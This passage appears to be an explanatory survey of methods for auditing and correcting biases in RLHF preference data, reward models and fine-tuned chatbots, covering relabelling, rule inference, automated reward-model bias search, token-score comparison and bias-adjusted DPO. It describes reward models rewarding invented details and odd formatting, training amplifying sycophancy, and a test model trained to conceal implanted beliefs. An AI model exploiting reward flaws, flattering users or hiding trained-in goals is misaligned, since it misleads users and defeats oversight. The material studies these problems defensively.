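The method that Movva and colleagues use to find features that predict raters' choices can also help correct the data. With it, they found that LMArena's visitors vote against refusals. They ranked the pairs of responses by how strongly each pair showed this feature, reversed the recorded choice for up to 1,000 of the top pairs, and retrained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change measurably.

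That is a large improvement for so few changes, but the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers did not use it to train a chatbot, so its effect on a finished model is unknown. Reversing the labels also overrode some votes that were probably deliberate, such as a visitor's vote for a gruesome story over a refusal, and replaced them with the researchers' view of what a model should do.

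The reversed votes also changed LMArena's ranking of finished models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. On this scale, a 112-point lead means winning about 66% of votes.

#### Inferring rules from choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI by having a model infer principles from choices people have already made. The model reads a pair of answers and the rater's choice, then proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then uses each rule to choose one answer, the other or neither in each pair. The final list contains the rules that best reproduce the raters' choices, excluding any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

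The table shows how three rules performed on two datasets. A rule unrelated to raters' choices would match about half of them.

| Rule: choose the answer that… | LMArena: pairs it applies to | LMArena: choices matched | PRISM: pairs it applies to | PRISM: choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 97.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% | 17.7% | 71.6% |
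| puts neutrality above information | 10.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 58.0% |

The first row is poor evidence that raters like padding. GPT-4o-mini, which applied the rules, labeled one answer "overly long" in nearly every pair, so it was probably just picking the longer one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested padding directly, most people rejected it.

Inferring rules from raters' choices can suggest reasons for their preferences, even with very little data. Participants from one region had ranked Mistral 7B unusually high in the PRISM dataset, and rules inferred from 30 of their choices suggested that they liked its concise answers. The researchers had too few choices to test this explanation on ones they hadn't used to infer the rules. They also warn that different lists of rules may fit the same data equally well, and that a rule can fit raters' choices without being the reason for them.

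A list of rules also doesn't settle what to do when the rules conflict. Suppose three rules favour the burglary list, and a fourth, about accuracy, favours the paragraph. A majority vote would choose the list, but a language model reading all four rules might decide that accuracy matters most. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that these two ways of applying the same list agreed on only 73% of pairs. It also found that when different models considered a rule relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 73% of the time, compared with 81% agreement within a single model.

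Rewriting weak rules, using examples of where they had worked and failed, raised agreement between the majority vote and the language model to 78%. Even then, the model's verdicts matched only about 66% of the raters' choices, so roughly a third of the choices did not fit the rules.

Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the votes against refusals on LMArena. An auditor relying only on the rules inferred by Inverse Constitutional AI might not have known that the dataset needed to be corrected for safety.

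### Auditing the reward model

Examining the preference pairs can't reveal what a reward model inherited from its base model. The SEAL study addressed this by comparing reward models trained with and without HH-RLHF, but only on features chosen in advance. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) looked for biases that nobody had listed. It studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

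The team chose 20 topics, including how-to guides and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write questions and answers on each. Another model looked for features that were more common in high-scoring answers. To test a feature, a model rewrote answers to add it while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the bias is the average, over these pairs, of

r(answer with the feature) − r(answer without it)

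Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the same pairs. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored answers with it higher on average but Claude chose them less than half the time.

The search ran for five rounds. Each round kept the features that best combined a high reward with a low preference rate from Claude, and a model proposed four variations of each for the next round. One line of variations began with typing errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40. Doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces between words, a feature few auditors would have thought to test for. Triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41, although Claude preferred the triple-spaced answer only 3% of the time.

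The search produced 17 candidate biases from seven of the 20 topics. The team tested them on new questions, with three models doing the rewriting, and confirmed 10.

For questions about events that had never happened, the reward model seemed to favour answers containing a made-up quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues followed up this possible bias with a broader test of invented detail. Answers with subtly false details scored 2.52 points higher on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead means raters would choose the invented version 93% of the time, but Claude chose it only 16% of the time.

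Some biases appeared only on particular topics. Across a broad mix of questions, the reward model favoured only one of seven kinds of formatting, bold text, but on how-to questions it also strongly favoured lists. An audit that averaged over all questions would have missed this.

#### What the search can miss

"Undesirable" here mostly means that Claude disliked the candidate bias. The team also removed candidates that did not seem undesirable to people, but people would never see a bias that Claude shares with the reward model. AI judges in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually chose the more agreeable answer, so this kind of search could overlook a reward for agreement. Some of the 17 candidates are also debatable. One was the suggestion that a believer in a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, which many people would consider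 reasonable advice.

Not every bias in a reward model affects the finished model. Optimisation can't amplify something the base model never does, and none of the sampled answers had triple spaces. But unsourced quotations from officials appeared in 1.6% of answers on the relevant topic, so optimisation could make those more common.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to explain a reward model's scores. From 50 pairs, this method found six possible biases, including preferences for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining three reward models against such biases improved their results on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability.

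Better benchmark results don't guarantee a better chatbot. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this with four cases that have the same reward model, repair and benchmark results but different base models. The repair helps in some cases and does harm in others. For example, a policy that can no longer gain reward by writing longer answers may add headings instead, and how many it adds depends on what the base model already tends to write.

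### Auditing the finished model

Because of such effects, developers have to test the finished model as well. Even-handedness tests check for political bias. Comparing answers to matched prompts can also expose biases that no rater could have seen, such as a model's tendency to convict speakers of one dialect more often than speakers of another. But these tests don't show where a bias came from.

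An auditor with more access can narrow down the source. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to compare the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. One test used a model trained on 52 false claims about what reward models favour (for example, recipes containing chocolate) and then trained to hide them. The tokens whose scores changed most pointed to many of the claims and to their common theme, AI reward models.

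The method recovered what fine-tuning had added even though the model had been trained to conceal it. A mild preference for lists might be harder to spot than a set of strange claims. Even if the comparison revealed that preference, it would show only that fine-tuning caused it, not whether it came from the raters' choices or from the rest of the fine-tuning data.

### Repairing a known bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs to retrain their reward models. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer.

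The answer with the feature is the worse one in every new pair, so the training can only push the reward model away from that feature. This training reduced disagreement with people by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but it did not help with lists, which the reward models hadn't been overrating. A developer therefore has to measure how much people like a feature before using this method.

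#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the reward model alone and subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − k · A(x, y)

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

k = max( 0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀) )

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, exp(β · r), of the agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

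Suppose a user wrongly believes that burglary has doubled. Half of the base model's answers agree, and each scores 0.405 higher than each correction. At β = 10, ordinary training would raise the share of agreeing answers to 98%. A penalty of 0.405 on each agreeing answer would keep the share at 50%. The penalty removes the effect of training but not the sycophancy the base model already had.

The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. If the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they only hint at agreement, those answers keep their full lead. Training then favours them, and 87% of the model's answers end up agreeing. Even an enormous penalty on the answers the detector catches would leave the figure at 85%. The developer also needs to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

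Shapira and colleagues' analysis of the penalty is theoretical. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet measured whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### A bias that every rater shares

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, adjust for raters' biases while training the language model itself. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

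P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) + θ_k · (δ_A − δ_B) )

Here δ is 1 if an answer has a feature that the developer has declared irrelevant, such as list formatting, and 0 if it doesn't. θ_k is rater k's bias towards that feature. If a rater who favours lists picks a list, the choice changes the model less because the extra term accounts for part of it, whereas picking a paragraph changes the model more. When both answers are lists or neither is, the extra term is zero and training works as in ordinary DPO.

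In the first test, 60 simulated raters judged answers signed with names that suggested the writer's gender and race. On average, the raters favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans. The table shows how often the models signed with a woman's name.

| Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 50% | 96% | about 55% |
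| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 47% | 97% | 49% |

Across both models and both kinds of name, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. A method that gives extra weight to badly served groups removed only 4–18%, because it relies on disagreement between groups and most of the simulated raters had the same bias.

The second test used MultiPref, a public dataset of choices by 227 real raters, who tended to favour longer answers. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens on average and the larger model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half the increase. Some questions need a longer answer, so it is unclear whether BA-DPO should have removed more.

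The same raters favoured formatted answers about as strongly as longer ones, but DPO hardly changed how often either model used formatting. A clear preference in the data therefore doesn't always change the model much.

#### What raters' choices can't determine

BA-DPO can also be used to audit individual raters. Its estimates of the simulated raters' biases correlated with the true values at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a company could use such estimates to flag biased raters during data collection, and recommend treating the estimates as personal data.

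Raters' choices show only how their biases differ from one another. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding an amount to the reward for a feature and subtracting it from every rater's bias changes no predicted choice. In an invented example, two raters choose between a burglary list and a paragraph, and two explanations fit their choices equally well.

| | Lists are no better | Lists are better by 0.4 |
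|---|---|---|
| First rater's bias towards lists | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second rater's bias towards lists | 0.4 | 0 |
| First rater picks the list | 73% | 73% |
| Second rater picks the list | 60% | 60% |

The first rater is more biased than the second by 0.6 under either explanation. Collecting more choices from these raters can't settle whether the second rater is biased or recognises a better answer. Even 10,000 raters couldn't settle it if they all leaned the same way. The choice between these explanations has a large effect on the finished model, because at β = 10 an extra 0.4 of reward multiplies the odds of a list by about 55.

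By default, BA-DPO treats the whole shared leaning as bias, so the trained model writes lists about as often as the base model did and keeps any bias the base model had. A developer can instead set a target, such as lists in half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target a normative decision that can't be derived from the data. They suggest that judgments from raters known to be unbiased could help, but somebody would still have to decide who those raters are.

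The developer also has to name the feature in advance. When the researchers named only one of the two planted biases, BA-DPO removed only part of it and left the other in the model. Similarly, a rival method that penalises length, used at its published strength, cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the use of formatting above the level under DPO.

### What outsiders can check

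Anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, but the other audits need material that companies mostly keep secret.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | Can outsiders run it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded pairs | Access to the raters | No |
| Relabelling, or inferring rules from choices | The preference pairs | No, only on public datasets |
| Search for reward model biases | Scores for answers the auditor supplies | Only if the company provides them |
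| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Token scores from both versions | Only if the company provides them |
| Even-handedness tests and matched prompts | Ordinary use of the chatbot | Yes |

The search by Wang and colleagues needs only a reward model's inputs and scores. A company could therefore let outside auditors run the search without giving them the model or the raters' data.

The law requires companies to disclose much less than these audits need. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used in training. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the types of labels they contain. A company can comply with either law without releasing the preference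 pairs, the raters' instructions or the reward model.

Voluntary disclosures, such as OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, can be more specific. But OpenAI did not publish users' clicks or the weight it had given them, so outsiders could not test whether the clicks caused the sycophancy.
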